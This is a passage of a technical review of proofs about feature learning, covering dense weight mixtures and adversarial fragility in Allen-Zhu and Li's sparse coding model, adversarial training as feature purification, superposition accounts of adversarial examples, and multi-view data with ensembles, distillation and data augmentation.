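Weight decay shrinks each component by a fraction of about 1/d per unit of training, so a component stops growing when it is about d times its push. The component along M₁ settles at about 1, and every other component settles at about k/d, which is 0.0028 in the example. The neuron ends up as

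wᵢ ≈ M₁ + 0.0028 · Σⱼ wⱼ*Mⱼ, summing over the 9,999 other atoms.

The second term is the *dense mixture*. It is tiny along any single atom but present along all of them.

Gradient descent adds the mixture Mw* because a small step along it slightly lowers the loss at the current weights, even though Mw* is a poor classifier on its own when the noise is strong. The step helps because neurons that have found their atoms already filter out most of the noise. Training on clean data does not remove the mixture later, because the mixture responds so weakly to clean inputs that it hardly affects the loss.

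Allen-Zhu and Li prove a lower bound on the average of ℓ′, so the push does not die out once the network fits its data. On some inputs ⟨w*, z⟩ is close to zero, and reversing the signs of a few weak atoms changes the label but barely changes the output. The network is therefore never confident about all inputs.

The atoms are exactly perpendicular, so the mixture cannot be a side effect of overlap between them. Allen-Zhu and Li chose perpendicular atoms partly to make this clear. They say their results extend to incoherent atoms and to dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions, but they do not claim an extension to more atoms than dimensions.

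### The two theorems

The main results assume k = d^0.36, polynomially many training examples and a small step size η. They hold with high probability from about d^1.01/η steps to d^(log d)/η steps, an upper limit that grows faster than any polynomial in d.

Theorem 5.1 has three parts:

- *The network learns features.* Taken over all neurons, the final weights are almost perpendicular to the starting weights and to one another.
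- *It is accurate.* The share of clean inputs that it misclassifies goes to zero as d grows.
- *It is not robust.* Adding δ = −τ · y · Mw*/‖Mw*‖ to the input makes the network misclassify almost every input, even when the length τ is slightly less than 1/√k.

Theorem 5.2 describes the weights. Every neuron has the form

wᵢ = Σ_{j in Nᵢ} αᵢⱼ wⱼ*Mⱼ + Σ_{j not in Nᵢ} βᵢⱼ wⱼ*Mⱼ.

The set Nᵢ contains the atoms that the neuron won. The random initialization alone determines this set, which has at most a constant number of members. At least a constant times d neurons have exactly one atom in Nᵢ, with a coefficient α larger than d^(−c) for a tiny c. Each β is smaller than about k/d, and the average β is of order k/d, up to similar tiny powers of d. The lower bound on the average shows that the mixture is present.

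### A worked attack

The mixture in the example consists of about 10,000 perpendicular pieces, each of length 0.0028, so its length is 0.0028 × √10,000 = 0.28. On a clean input, its response is 0.0028 times the sum ⟨w*, z⟩, which has magnitude about 1, so the response is about 0.003. The neuron's own atom contributes 0.19 when it is present, so the mixture changes the neuron's response by less than 2%.

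A perturbation of length 0.19 that points along Mw* and against the correct label is about a fifth as long as the signal. Its inner product with the mixture is 0.28 × 0.19 = 0.053, so adding it to the input shifts every neuron's reading by about 0.053. This is not enough for the neurons that were off to exceed the bias. But 28 neurons were already on, and their shifts all have the same sign because they have the same mixture, so the output moves by about 28 × 0.053 = 1.5.

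The clean output was a sum of 28 readings of ±0.19, so its typical size was about 1. If we treat the output as Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the attack reverses the answer on roughly 87% of inputs.

A network whose neurons were pure atoms would resist the same attack. The perturbation is spread over 10,000 atoms, with a component of only 0.0019 along each, so the 28 active neurons would shift the output by 0.05 in total, reversing about 4% of answers. A linear classifier along Mw* is far more fragile than either network, since a perturbation of length 0.01 shifts its output by 1.

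For general k and d, this estimate of the shift is k^1.5/√d, which exceeds 1 only if k is larger than d^(1/3). When k = d^0.36, just above that threshold, the shift is d^0.04, which grows without limit but extremely slowly. The theorem's "almost every input" therefore describes networks much larger than the one in the example.

The attack uses the atoms and the label weights but nothing about the particular network, so the same perturbation works against any network trained in this way, whatever its random start. Allen-Zhu and Li offer this to explain why adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) that fool one network often fool others. More data does not prevent the attack, since the theorem holds even with infinitely many training examples.

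They also stress that a robust network would minimise the training loss just as well, so the weakness comes from how gradient descent learns on this kind of data. They note that ordinary training does reach the best possible robustness on well-behaved mixtures of Gaussians with linear labels. In their own setting, training on perturbed inputs removes most of the mixture from the neurons' weights.

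### Does this count as recovery?

By the definition used so far, the neuron in the example has found its atom. Its cosine similarity with the atom is 1/√(1 + 0.28²) ≈ 0.96, which would pass the cut-off of 0.946 that Chen and colleagues used in their simulations. The length of the mixture relative to the atom is k/√d, which goes to zero for any k the theorem allows, so the cosine similarity goes to 1. It does so slowly if k is close to √d. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the mixture would be as long as the atom, and the cosine similarity would be only 0.71.

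But Allen-Zhu and Li use the sparse coding model to explain how ordinary and adversarial training differ. They write that their main point is "not to show neural networks can do sparse coding". They suggest reading their result as a failure of recovery, because ordinary training does not learn the exact dictionary even with biases tuned to imitate dictionary learning.

I think both interpretations are right, and which one matters depends on the use. A mixture that changes a neuron's response by 2% matters little for identifying what the neuron responds to. But on inputs unlike the training data, these mixtures add up across neurons and may determine the output, so predicting the network's behavior there requires accounting for them.

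The recovery also relies on three favourable conditions. Every atom has a similar influence on the label, whereas a real label such as "cat" presumably depends on a small share of the features in a photograph. The atoms appear independently, so a neuron gains nothing by responding to two that usually appear together. The bias, which is raised by hand, prevents the neurons from settling on the sum. The theorem does not guarantee that any neuron finds an atom if these conditions fail.

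### Later theorems

Theorems from 2024 also show that ordinary training can leave a network accurate but fragile. They relax some of these assumptions, usually by using a different data model.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) extends part of the argument to the squared, absolute and logistic losses. It proves that many settings of the weights and biases perform well on clean inputs without purified features, which supports the claim that clean data hardly distinguishes pure neurons from mixed ones. However, the theorem only shows that these solutions exist, so we still rely on Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis to know which one gradient descent finds.

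*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) follows the training process. It uses several classes instead of two labels, and instead of a fully connected network it uses a convolutional one, which applies the same weights to each patch of the input. Its inputs contain robust features, which are sparse and which small perturbations cannot disguise, and non-robust features, which are dense and easy to disguise. Gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust ones. This failure is worse than the small dense mixture in *Feature Purification*, because the non-robust features dominate the network. It is also less surprising, because those features are already in the data. In *Feature Purification* the data contain only sparse atoms, and gradient descent produces the dense direction.

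*Feature Averaging* (2024) comes closer to explaining when recovery fails. It studies two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss, in which each neuron has its own bias. Earlier work on nearly the same data had shown that an accurate network can withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d. The paper proves that gradient descent instead reaches a network whose robust radius is smaller by a factor of order √k, where k is a parameter of that paper's data, not the sparsity used here. As the title indicates, gradient descent tends towards averages of features in this setting, so giving each neuron its own bias is not enough to make the network separate them.

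*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the dense mixture to explain why ordinary training leaves networks fragile. It adopts the formula for a neuron as an atom plus k/d of all the others, but describes k as the number of image categories. In the theorem, k is the number of active atoms in an input. Nobody knows that number for a photograph, so the formula does not predict the size of the mixture in a real network.

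*Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) allows more features than dimensions, which none of Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems do, and avoids assumptions about the distribution of the data. It can do so because it replaces gradient descent with an algorithm based on *queries*, in which the learner chooses the inputs and observes the outputs of the function whose features it wants to find. This is a reasonable model of a researcher examining a finished network, but it does not explain how training put the features there, since a network in training does not choose its examples.

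## Proofs for adversarial training: removing the dense mixture

Clean training leaves the dense mixture in place because the mixture hardly affects the loss on clean inputs. Before each weight update, adversarial training searches for a small perturbation of each training input that increases the loss. It then trains on the perturbed inputs, where the mixture does affect the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this process, which they call *feature purification*, makes their two-layer network robust while barely changing its weights.

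### Clean error and robust error

The *clean error* of a classifier f is the share of inputs that it gets wrong. The *robust error* also counts an input as wrong if some small perturbation would make f wrong:

Pr[ there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ τ and sign(f(x + δ)) ≠ y ].

Here τ is the largest ‖δ‖ the attacker may use. The norm can be ℓ2 (the ordinary length of δ) or ℓ∞ (the largest change to any single coordinate).

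Nobody can try every δ, so adversarial training needs an algorithm that finds a bad one quickly. The *fast gradient method* computes the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which a change to the input raises the output fastest, and spends the whole budget against the correct label. For ℓ2 attacks,

δ = −τ · y · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

Each training step computes a perturbation δ for every example using the current weights, then takes one gradient descent step on the loss at x + δ with the original label. A network may learn to resist the perturbations this method finds and still fail against those from a better method, so low error on them does not by itself establish low robust error.

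### What a threshold can withstand

Consider again the classifier that knows the atoms, discards readings ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩ below 1/(2√k) and adds up the rest with their label weights. In the running example, with 10,000 dimensions and 28 active atoms, the cut-off is 0.095, half the minimum strength of an active atom. (The numerical examples below again ignore constants, take every label weight as +1 or −1, and leave out the noise.)

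An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of τ = 0.05 can change each reading by at most 0.05, because each atom has length 1. This is too little to lift an absent atom over the cut-off or push an active one below it, so the attacker can change the output only through the 28 readings that already count. The best attack spreads the perturbation evenly over those 28 atoms and shifts the sum by τ√k = 0.26. If the sum is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, this reverses about 21% of answers. The same budget shifts the output of a linear classifier along Mw* by 5, which reverses nearly all of them.

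In general, the threshold classifier is robust to any perturbation much shorter than 1/√k, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that no classifier can do better. No linear classifier is robust even to perturbations of length 1/√d. Low-degree polynomials have a similar problem because they cannot reproduce a cut-off. Cubing each reading suppresses the noise, but an atom of strength 1 then counts about 150 times as much as an atom of strength 0.19, when it should count about five times as much.

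The same idea works for models that compute a sparse code explicitly. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) studies a linear classifier applied to the code z that minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ for a learned dictionary D. The paper's *encoder gap* measures how far the unused atoms are from entering the code. If the gap is large enough relative to the attacker's budget, the classifier's margin and the overlap between atoms, the attacker cannot change the label. Researchers can measure this gap, unlike the assumptions of the sparse coding model, and Sulam and colleagues found it was positive on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. But the guarantee applies to any dictionary with a large gap, whether or not its columns are the true atoms.

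### How perturbed inputs reverse the push

In clean training, each input that switches a neuron on pushes it along Mw* in proportion to y⟨w*, z⟩, which is never negative. On a perturbed input, that factor becomes

y⟨Mw*, x + δ⟩ = |⟨w*, z⟩| + y⟨Mw*, δ⟩.

The last term is negative whenever the attack has a component along Mw* that opposes the label. For the clean-trained network in the example, the fast gradient attack points mostly in this direction (the absolute value of its cosine similarity with Mw* is about 0.84) because all 28 active neurons contain the same mixture. With τ = 0.05 and Mw* of length 100, the last term is about −4.2 and the first is about 1, so the push now points away from Mw* and the mixture shrinks.

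As the mixture shrinks, the attack turns towards the active atoms and the last term weakens to about −0.26, so the push becomes positive again. We should therefore expect training to settle with a small amount of the mixture left.

### The theorem on adversarial training

Theorem 5.3 begins with a network that has already finished clean training. Adversarial training then runs for about k^(2+c)/η steps, where η is the step size and c a small constant. In the example this is roughly 800/η steps, compared with 11,000/η for the clean phase. The budget τ may be as large as 1/k^(0.5+c), just below the limit for the threshold classifier. With high probability, three things hold:

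- *The weights barely move.* The sum of the squared changes to the weight vectors is a vanishing fraction of the sum of their squared lengths.
- *The network resists the attack it trained on.* This holds for essentially any perturbation algorithm, good or bad.
- *The network resists every attack* of the same length, if the algorithm was the fast gradient method.

At nearly the same budget, the clean-trained network has a robust error close to 1.

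The proof compares the network with an ideal one in which each neuron keeps only the atoms it won at the start. Attacks of this size barely raise the ideal network's loss, and its weights are close to the clean-trained weights because the mixture in each neuron has length about k/√d. The frozen-pattern argument from clean training then shows that gradient descent on perturbed inputs stays about as close to the ideal network as it began and reaches nearly the same average loss.

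The third result depends on the perturbation δ being so small that it switches very few neurons on or off. The network is therefore almost linear in δ around most inputs. For a linear function, the gradient gives the worst direction, so a network that is robust to the fast gradient method is also robust to other attacks of the same size.

At the realistic size used in the example, with τ = 0.05, purification nearly halves the output shift caused by the best attack, from about 0.48 for the clean-trained network to 0.26 for a network of pure atoms. The share of answers the attack reverses falls from roughly 37% to 21%. In general, the mixture multiplies the network's sensitivity by about √(1 + k³/d). When k = d^0.36, this factor reaches 10 only at around d = 10²⁵.

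The range of k is also narrow, because the mixture begins to matter at k = d^(1/3) and the proof for adversarial training requires k to stay below about d^0.4. This is probably why the main results use k = d^0.36.

### Robust networks need not consist of atoms

Theorem 5.3 does not establish that adversarial training recovers the dictionary. It covers any perturbation algorithm, and a poor one may leave most of the mixture in place, so Allen-Zhu and Li explain in a footnote that they cannot characterise the final weights exactly. With a good algorithm, robustness implies only that the mixture is gone "at least in terms of functionality". They come close to a stronger claim when they introduce their results, writing that training can "indeed recover" a network whose neurons are the atoms.

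A network can behave as if its neurons were pure even when their weights are not. Suppose two neurons have both won atom 1, and their weights are M₁ + v and M₁ − v, where v is a small dense mixture. They are active on the same inputs, so the mixtures cancel in the output. Gradient descent probably doesn't produce this arrangement, since clean training adds mixtures of the same sign to both neurons, but the theorem does not exclude it. Purification also does not separate atoms that a neuron won together. The ideal network in the proof keeps all of them, so a neuron that started with two atoms may finish with two.

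The theorem also doesn't directly cover adversarial training from a random start, which is the usual practice. Allen-Zhu and Li start from clean-trained weights so that they can compare each neuron before and after adversarial training. Two separately trained networks might have the same neurons in a different order, among other differences that are hard to account for. They expect, but do not prove, that adversarial training from a random start avoids learning the mixture in the first place. In their experiments on an image network, the two starting points gave almost the same robust accuracy.

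### Attacks that change every coordinate

Purification matters far more when the attacker is limited in how much each pixel can change, as in much of the work on images, than when the limit is on the total length of the perturbation. In the simplest dictionary, each atom is a single input coordinate. Suppose the attacker can change every coordinate by τ = 0.002. In a clean-trained network, the mixture in each neuron has 10,000 components of size 0.0028, and the attacker can make all of them add up, shifting the neuron's reading by 28τ. The 28 active neurons together shift the output by 784τ, or about 1.6. In a purified network, only the 28 active atoms contribute, and the output moves by 28τ, or 0.056. The attack reverses about 89% of answers in the first network and 4% in the second.

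Theorem 5.4 shows that, in this case, a network fails against ℓ∞ attacks of size about 1/k² after clean training but withstands attacks of up to about 1/k^1.75 after adversarial training. For k = 28, these sizes are about 0.0013 and 0.0029. Here k can be any small power of d up to d^0.399, with no lower limit like d^(1/3).

In exchange, the theorem needs the extra assumption that the absolute values in each row and each column of the dictionary M have a small sum. The atoms in this report's first example violate this assumption because their entries all have the same absolute value. In 10,000 dimensions, such an atom has entries of ±0.01. An attacker who changes each coordinate by 0.002 can raise the reading of an absent atom by 0.2, which is enough to imitate an active one.

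### Why the kernel model cannot be robust

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that the neural tangent kernel, which describes a network whose weights barely move, cannot learn this task robustly, even in an easy setting with single-coordinate atoms and no noise. Theorem 5.6 shows that for any kernel model of polynomial width, ℓ∞ attacks of size 1/k^100 raise the robust error to at least about one half. (The paper prints k = 1/d^c, but k must be d^c, as in the full version in the appendix.) For the same k, an adversarially trained network withstands much larger attacks, of size about 1/k^1.75. Polynomials of constant degree also fail, because kernel models can represent them.

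A kernel model's on–off patterns come from random weights that each respond to all coordinates. Allen-Zhu and Li show that some perturbation δ, tiny in every coordinate, therefore changes the model's output more than most sparse inputs z do. The outputs at δ + z and δ − z then have the same sign, but z and −z have opposite labels, so the model misclassifies at least one of the perturbed inputs. This argument fails for a purified network because each neuron responds to a single atom. A perturbation δ that is tiny along every atom stays below every neuron's threshold, so the output at δ alone is zero.

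The result is purely asymptotic. The proof requires τ^(100000(C+1)) to be at least 1/d, where the model has at most d^C neurons and C is more than 1. For d = 10,000, τ must be above 0.9999, and an attacker with that budget can erase any input because no coordinate is larger than 1. The constants may well be loose, but the proof does not show that kernel models of practical size do worse than trained networks under small attacks.

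### Robust pre-training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it would help to do it once, on a general network, and then adapt that network to new tasks by ordinary training. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, by Xing, Lin and colleagues, gives conditions under which the robustness carries over to the new tasks. It uses nearly the same sparse coding model but studies which networks have the lowest adversarial loss, without analyzing gradient descent.

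In this analysis, each neuron may contain up to m atoms at similar strength, with no dense mixture of tiny components. Suppose a neuron contains M₁ and M₂ and an input contains only atom 1. The neuron is on, so an attacker can also change its output by pushing the input along M₂. With pure neurons, the attacker can exploit about k atoms and change the network's output by an amount of order τ√k. With m atoms per neuron, this becomes τ√(mk), so for m = 9 the attack is three times as strong.

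The key assumption is that inputs are sparse. If every atom were active in every input, the attacker could already reach all of them, and separating the atoms would not help. With sparse inputs, any network close to the lowest adversarial loss has a single atom in nearly every neuron. This result addresses the separation of atoms, which the theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li leaves open, but it does not show that training reaches a network with loss that low.

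Xing and colleagues then freeze the pre-trained neurons and fit only a new output layer on clean data. If every neuron contains one atom, the new classifier is about as robust as a network of pure atoms can be. If the pre-training was clean, some equally accurate pre-trained networks give a fragile classifier.

The argument also extends to *contrastive learning*, which trains a network without labels to tell whether two inputs are views of the same object. In this setting, only pairs of different objects encourage purification. An attack on one view may make an absent atom appear present, but the network scores a pair by multiplying matching features. If the other view shows the same object, it also lacks that atom, so the product stays near zero. If it shows a different object, it may contain the atom, and the attack then changes the score.

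Their experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image network, agree with the claim about new tasks. After adversarial pre-training with labels on CIFAR-10, and with an output layer trained on clean images, the network classified 84.7% of clean images and 42.9% of attacked images correctly. With clean pre-training, the figures were 95.5% and 0.1%. Adversarial contrastive pre-training gave 83.1% and 39.3%. Robustness can therefore carry over, but these results do not establish that purified neurons are the reason.

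### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Ilyas and co-authors argued in 2019 that networks are fragile because they use features that predict the label on new data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li regard their theorems as strong support for this view, since their network generalises well after clean training but is still fragile. The two accounts agree only partly, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's model the fragile direction comes from gradient descent and not from the data.

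*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* is closer to the view of Ilyas and co-authors, because its inputs contain fragile features from the start. It proves that adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the fragile ones, whereas in *Feature Purification* adversarial training only cleans up the features the network already has, without adding or discarding any. If the first account holds for a real network, adversarial training should change which patterns its neurons detect, but if the second holds, each neuron should keep its pattern and lose only a small component.

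A more recent explanation is superposition. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the feature directions vⱼ overlap, and the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, summing over the other features i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i. As *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains, the sum stays small on natural inputs because most features are absent, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. The paper's examples include ResNet-18, which reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. If those 1,000 directions were random, ten other features with random signs would typically disturb a reading by 0.14 times their strength. An attacker who could set the signs of all 999 others would disturb it by about 35 times their strength.

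*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. The paper also argues that superposition makes perturbations look like noise, because they act on many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. But the noisy appearance doesn't distinguish the two theories, because a sum of all the atoms would also look like noise.

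A better test is a network with enough dimensions for every feature. If superposition causes the fragility, such a network should have little of it, because its features need not overlap. Allen-Zhu and Li predict that it will still be fragile, since clean training adds the mixture even when the atoms are perpendicular. The two theories also differ on why an attack on one network often works on another. For Allen-Zhu and Li, the task alone determines the direction of the attack. Under superposition, separately trained networks would have to overlap the same features in similar ways, and something in the data would have to cause this.

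## Proofs for multi-view data: one network learns only some of the features

In *Feature Purification*, every atom affects the label, so a network that missed half of them would misclassify many inputs. Photographs usually show more features than are needed to label them. A picture of a car tends to show headlights, wheels and windows, any one of which is enough to recognise the car. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, model this redundancy. They prove that a network trained on such data learns only about half of the features, even though it classifies every training example correctly.

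### The multi-view data model

There are k classes, and each has two features of its own, so the dictionary has 2k atoms, all perpendicular and of length 1. An input is a collection of k² patches, which stand for small regions of an image. Each patch is a vector with d entries, where d is a large power of k. A feature that is present in the image appears in a few patches, and a patch p that carries feature v has the form

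xₚ = zₚv + (at most 1/k^1.5 of every feature) + ξₚ,

where zₚ is the strength of the feature and ξₚ is random noise. The other patches contain only the last two terms.

To generate an image, we pick a label at random and include both features of that class. We then add each feature of the other classes with probability s/k, where s is at most k^0.2. With 100 classes, an image has up to about 7 of the 200 features. There are two kinds of image:

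- In a *multi-view* image, both features of the correct class have a total strength of at least 1, and features of other classes have at most 0.4.
- In a *single-view* image, one feature of the correct class has a strength of at least 1 and the other leaves only a trace. Traces of other classes are also present, and for large k they are stronger than the trace of the correct class.

A small fraction μ of images are single-view. The training set has k^1.2/μ images, so about k^1.2 of them are single-view, which is about 2.5 per class if k = 100.

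The network is convolutional, and its score for class i is

Fᵢ(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ σ(⟨wᵢᵣ, xₚ⟩),

summed over the neurons r that belong to class i and over all patches p. The function σ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative readings, z⁴/(4ϱ³) for readings z between 0 and a small threshold ϱ, and z − ¾ϱ above that.

The smoothed ReLU suppresses noise, as the bias did in *Feature Purification*. Suppose k = 100, ϱ = 0.2 and a neuron equals one feature. Up to 10,000 patches may each contain 0.001 of this feature as noise. A linear neuron would add this noise up to 10, ten times the signal. The smoothed ReLU turns each 0.001 into about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so the total is less than a millionth.

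Two neurons per class, one for each feature, would therefore classify these images correctly. Gradient descent does not find this solution, even when the network has many more neurons.

### One view takes off first

The weights start as random numbers of typical size 1/√k. For a given feature, let Λ be its largest inner product with any neuron of its class. While Λ is below the threshold ϱ, each step increases it in proportion to the slope of σ, which is proportional to Λ³. In continuous time this is

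dΛ/dt = cΛ³, with the solution Λ(t) = Λ₀ / √(1 − 2cΛ₀²t),

where Λ₀ is the starting value. The feature grows very slowly for a long time and then takes off at around t = 1/(2cΛ₀²). If one feature of a class starts 10% ahead of the other, it takes off after 83% of the time the other would need. By then the other has grown only 2.4 times.

σ grows as the fourth power of small readings, and the proof needs a power of at least 3. If σ were quadratic there, both features would grow exponentially at the same rate, the 10% lead would stay at 10%, and the network would learn both at almost the same time.

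Which feature wins depends on both the data and the random initialization. If feature 1 is consistently 1.2 times as strong as feature 2 in the images (with each in a single patch), feature 2 wins only if it starts at least 44% ahead. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker feature still wins for a non-negligible share of random initializations. Near-ties are rare, so in almost all of the k classes one feature clearly wins.

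In *Feature Purification*, the random starting weights also determine which atoms each neuron learns, but at least one neuron learns each atom. In the multi-view setting, learning either of a class's two features corrects the same errors, so the first feature to grow removes the errors from which the network would have learned the other.

### The gradient fades and the network memorises the rest

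The gradient that an image of class i contributes to that class's neurons is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Every multi-view image of the class contains the winning feature at full strength. Once that feature has grown, p is close to 1 for all of these images, and their gradients almost vanish. The losing feature is still about as small as it was at the start, although it predicts the label equally well.

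The network now misclassifies only the single-view images that show the losing feature, about one per class in the example. It could in principle learn the feature from these images, but its neurons barely respond to it, and the gradient that would strengthen their response is proportional to the cube of that small response.

Memorisation is faster. The image also contains a trace of the winning feature, and the winning neurons are now large enough to respond to the patches with that trace. Gradient descent then adds a little of those patches, including their noise ξₚ, to the neurons. In so many dimensions, this noise is almost perpendicular to every other patch, so adding it raises this image's score and hardly affects the scores of other images. Eventually the network classifies this image correctly too, and the image's contribution to the gradient also shrinks.

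This does not help with a new image, because its noise is different. If the new image shows only the feature the network missed, the network responds to a trace of the correct class and to stronger traces of other classes, so it gives the wrong label.

### What a single network recovers

Theorem 1 states that after enough training the network classifies every training image correctly, and its error on new images is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. The errors are on the roughly half of single-view images that show the feature it missed. The test error is almost the same for every random start, so it does not reveal that networks from different starts learn different features.

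The theorem holds for any number of neurons per class from a power of log k up to k, so widening the network within this range does not make it learn all the features. Training the sum of ten networks' outputs as one model is equivalent to training a single network with ten times as many neurons, so the theorem still applies if the total is at most k per class. Once one of the ten learns one of a class's two features, the summed model already fits most of that class's training examples, and the gradient becomes too small for the others to learn the second feature.

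The missing features are easy to identify from the data, because each patch contains at most one strong feature, which is the easiest case for the uniqueness theorems. Training to reconstruct the patches would favor representing all 2k atoms, but classification requires only one per class. So the sparse coding model is not enough by itself to guarantee full recovery.

Even the features that the network learns do not meet the definition of recovery used so far. Allen-Zhu and Li measure learning by the inner product between a neuron and an atom, not by cosine similarity. Each weight vector starts as a random vector of length about √(d/k), and gradient descent changes it only along directions in the training patches. The basic version of the theorem has no weight decay, so most of the random vector remains. The component along the winning atom ends up at around 1 (ignoring logarithmic factors).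 If k = 100 and d = 1,000,000, the random part has length 100 and the cosine similarity is about 0.01. The random part barely affects the output, because its inner product with any patch is small.

### Why several networks find every view

A small example from the paper shows why averaging helps. Class 1 has features v₁ and v₂, and class 2 has v₃ and v₄. In 80% of images both features of the correct class have strength 1, and in the other 20% only one of them is present. Every image also contains one feature of the wrong class at strength 0.1. (This is only an illustration, since with just two classes the theorem needs more features per class.)

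Suppose one random start leads network A to learn v₁ and v₃, and another leads network B to learn v₂ and v₄. The table shows their scores for classes 1 and 2 on three single-view images, assuming each network adds up the strengths of the features it has learned.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class 1: v₂, trace of v₃ | (0, 0.1), wrong | (1, 0), right | (0.5, 0.05), right |
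| Class 1: v₁, trace of v₄ | (1, 0), right | (0, 0.1), wrong | (0.5, 0.05), right |
| Class 2: v₃, trace of v₁ | (0.1, 1), right | (0, 0), tie | (0.05, 0.5), right |

Each network is right on about 90% of new images, and the average is right on all of them. If the two features of a class are equally likely to win, L networks all miss a given feature with probability 1/2^L, so the error falls from μ/2 for one network to μ/4 for two and about μ/1,000 for ten. Theorem 2 proves that the average of a number of networks that grows only like a power of log k has an error of at most 0.001μ. (The paper's introduction gives the looser figure of 0.01μ.)

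### How soft labels teach the missing view

In *knowledge distillation*, a new network (the student) learns to match a trained model's output probabilities, known as soft labels. Theorem 3 proves that a student of the same size as one of the original networks, trained on the same images, reaches the accuracy of the ensemble. A single network is therefore large enough to learn all the features, but training on the true labels does not lead it to do so.

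In the two-class example, take a class 1 image that contains v₁, v₂ and a trace of v₄. The ensemble has learned all four features, so its scores are proportional to (2, 0.1). Suppose the student has learned both features of class 1 but only v₃ for class 2, so its scores are (2, 0). Converting these scores directly into probabilities gives class 2 a probability of 13.0% for the ensemble and 11.9% for the student. Training on true labels would not make the student learn v₄ from this image, since the image belongs to class 1. But when the student is trained to match the ensemble, its class 2 probability is too low on exactly the images with a trace of v₄, so gradient descent strengthens v₄ in its class 2 neurons.

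The student thus learns the missing feature of one class from pictures of another. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes. A network that recognises cats only by their ears could then learn to recognise eyes from the small probability of "cat" that the ensemble gives to some pictures of cars.

The proof uses a modified form of distillation. It scales down and caps the scores before turning them into probabilities, so that small differences between scores still show in the probabilities. It corrects the student only on classes where the student's probability is lower than the ensemble's.

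*Self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a single network of the same kind, also helps. Theorem 4 starts with two networks F and G, trained separately from different random starts, and continues to train F to match G. F keeps its own features and learns those of G. In about half of the classes, the two networks had learned different features, so F now has both. In the rest it still misses one. F therefore misclassifies about a quarter of the single-view images, and the theorem bounds the error at 0.26μ. The theorem also assumes that the two features of each class are equally strong in multi-view images.

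These theorems explain relative improvements better than absolute ones. In the main setting, μ shrinks as a power of 1/k, so all of these errors are small. The theorems could explain a gain of several percentage points on real images only if single-view examples were fairly common, but the proof that a single network misses features requires them to be scarce in the training set.

The paper also includes experiments on data without multi-view structure. When the inputs were Gaussian or mixtures of Gaussians and small random networks determined the labels, averaging ten networks brought almost no gain. This fits the theory, although Gaussian data differ from photographs in many other ways. (The paper's experiments on real images belong with the other measurements on trained networks.)

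### Data augmentation can recover the missing view

*Data augmentation* is training on altered copies of the images. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that random cropping might also force a network to learn several views, because a crop may remove the view the network relies on. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar analysed this kind of effect in the multi-view model in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022), and found that augmentation changes the relative importance of features, making a network more likely to learn informative but hard-to-learn ones.

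Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, prove a sharper result for nearly the same data and network. They assume that augmentation sometimes weakens one feature of the correct class, possibly to a strength below 0.4, the maximum for a feature of another class. A network that relies on this feature alone then cannot classify the image reliably. Augmentation does this to multi-view images, which are plentiful, so the errors persist until the network has learned both features. In their theorem, the trained network classifies nearly all single-view images correctly, compared with about half after ordinary training. They apply this result to random cropping, colour changes, and *Cutout*, which blanks out a square of the image, but they assume that these methods weaken single features in this way rather than deriving it from how each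 method works.

The evidence on *Mixup*, which blends two images and their labels, is less clear. In *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove that training on exact midpoints of pairs of images leads the network to learn both features of each class, whereas ordinary training learns only one. Their proof requires the strengths of the two features to depend on each other, for example by always adding up to 1. The label of a midpoint is half one class and half the other, so the network should give both classes the same score. In this example, a network that uses both features always does so, because the strengths have the same total in each class, but the scores of a network that uses one feature per class vary with the strength of that feature.

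Li and colleagues, by contrast, prove that blending strengthens the learned features, which helps on noisier images but leaves accuracy on ordinary test images unchanged. The network still misses one feature per class, because blending weakens both features together and either one alone remains enough to classify an image.

The two results are compatible because they assume different kinds of blending. Li and colleagues require the features of the original image to remain stronger than those mixed in, which excludes midpoints. They show that training on blended labels is equivalent to training on the first image's label with a different distribution of blending weights. If the original weights are uniform between 0 and 1, the first image has the smaller weight in a quarter of the blends under the new distribution. Those blends violate the requirement, so the theorem covers a milder form of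 Mixup than the one in common use.

Mixup may also help networks learn rare features. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) studies data in which some examples contain a common feature and others a rare one. Ordinary training learns the two features almost separately, but Mixup blends examples of both kinds, so learning one feature becomes closely linked to learning the other.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, so it both removes and mixes features. Li and colleagues prove that this combination makes the network learn both features of each class and strengthens them. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) had already analysed the two methods for two-class problems.

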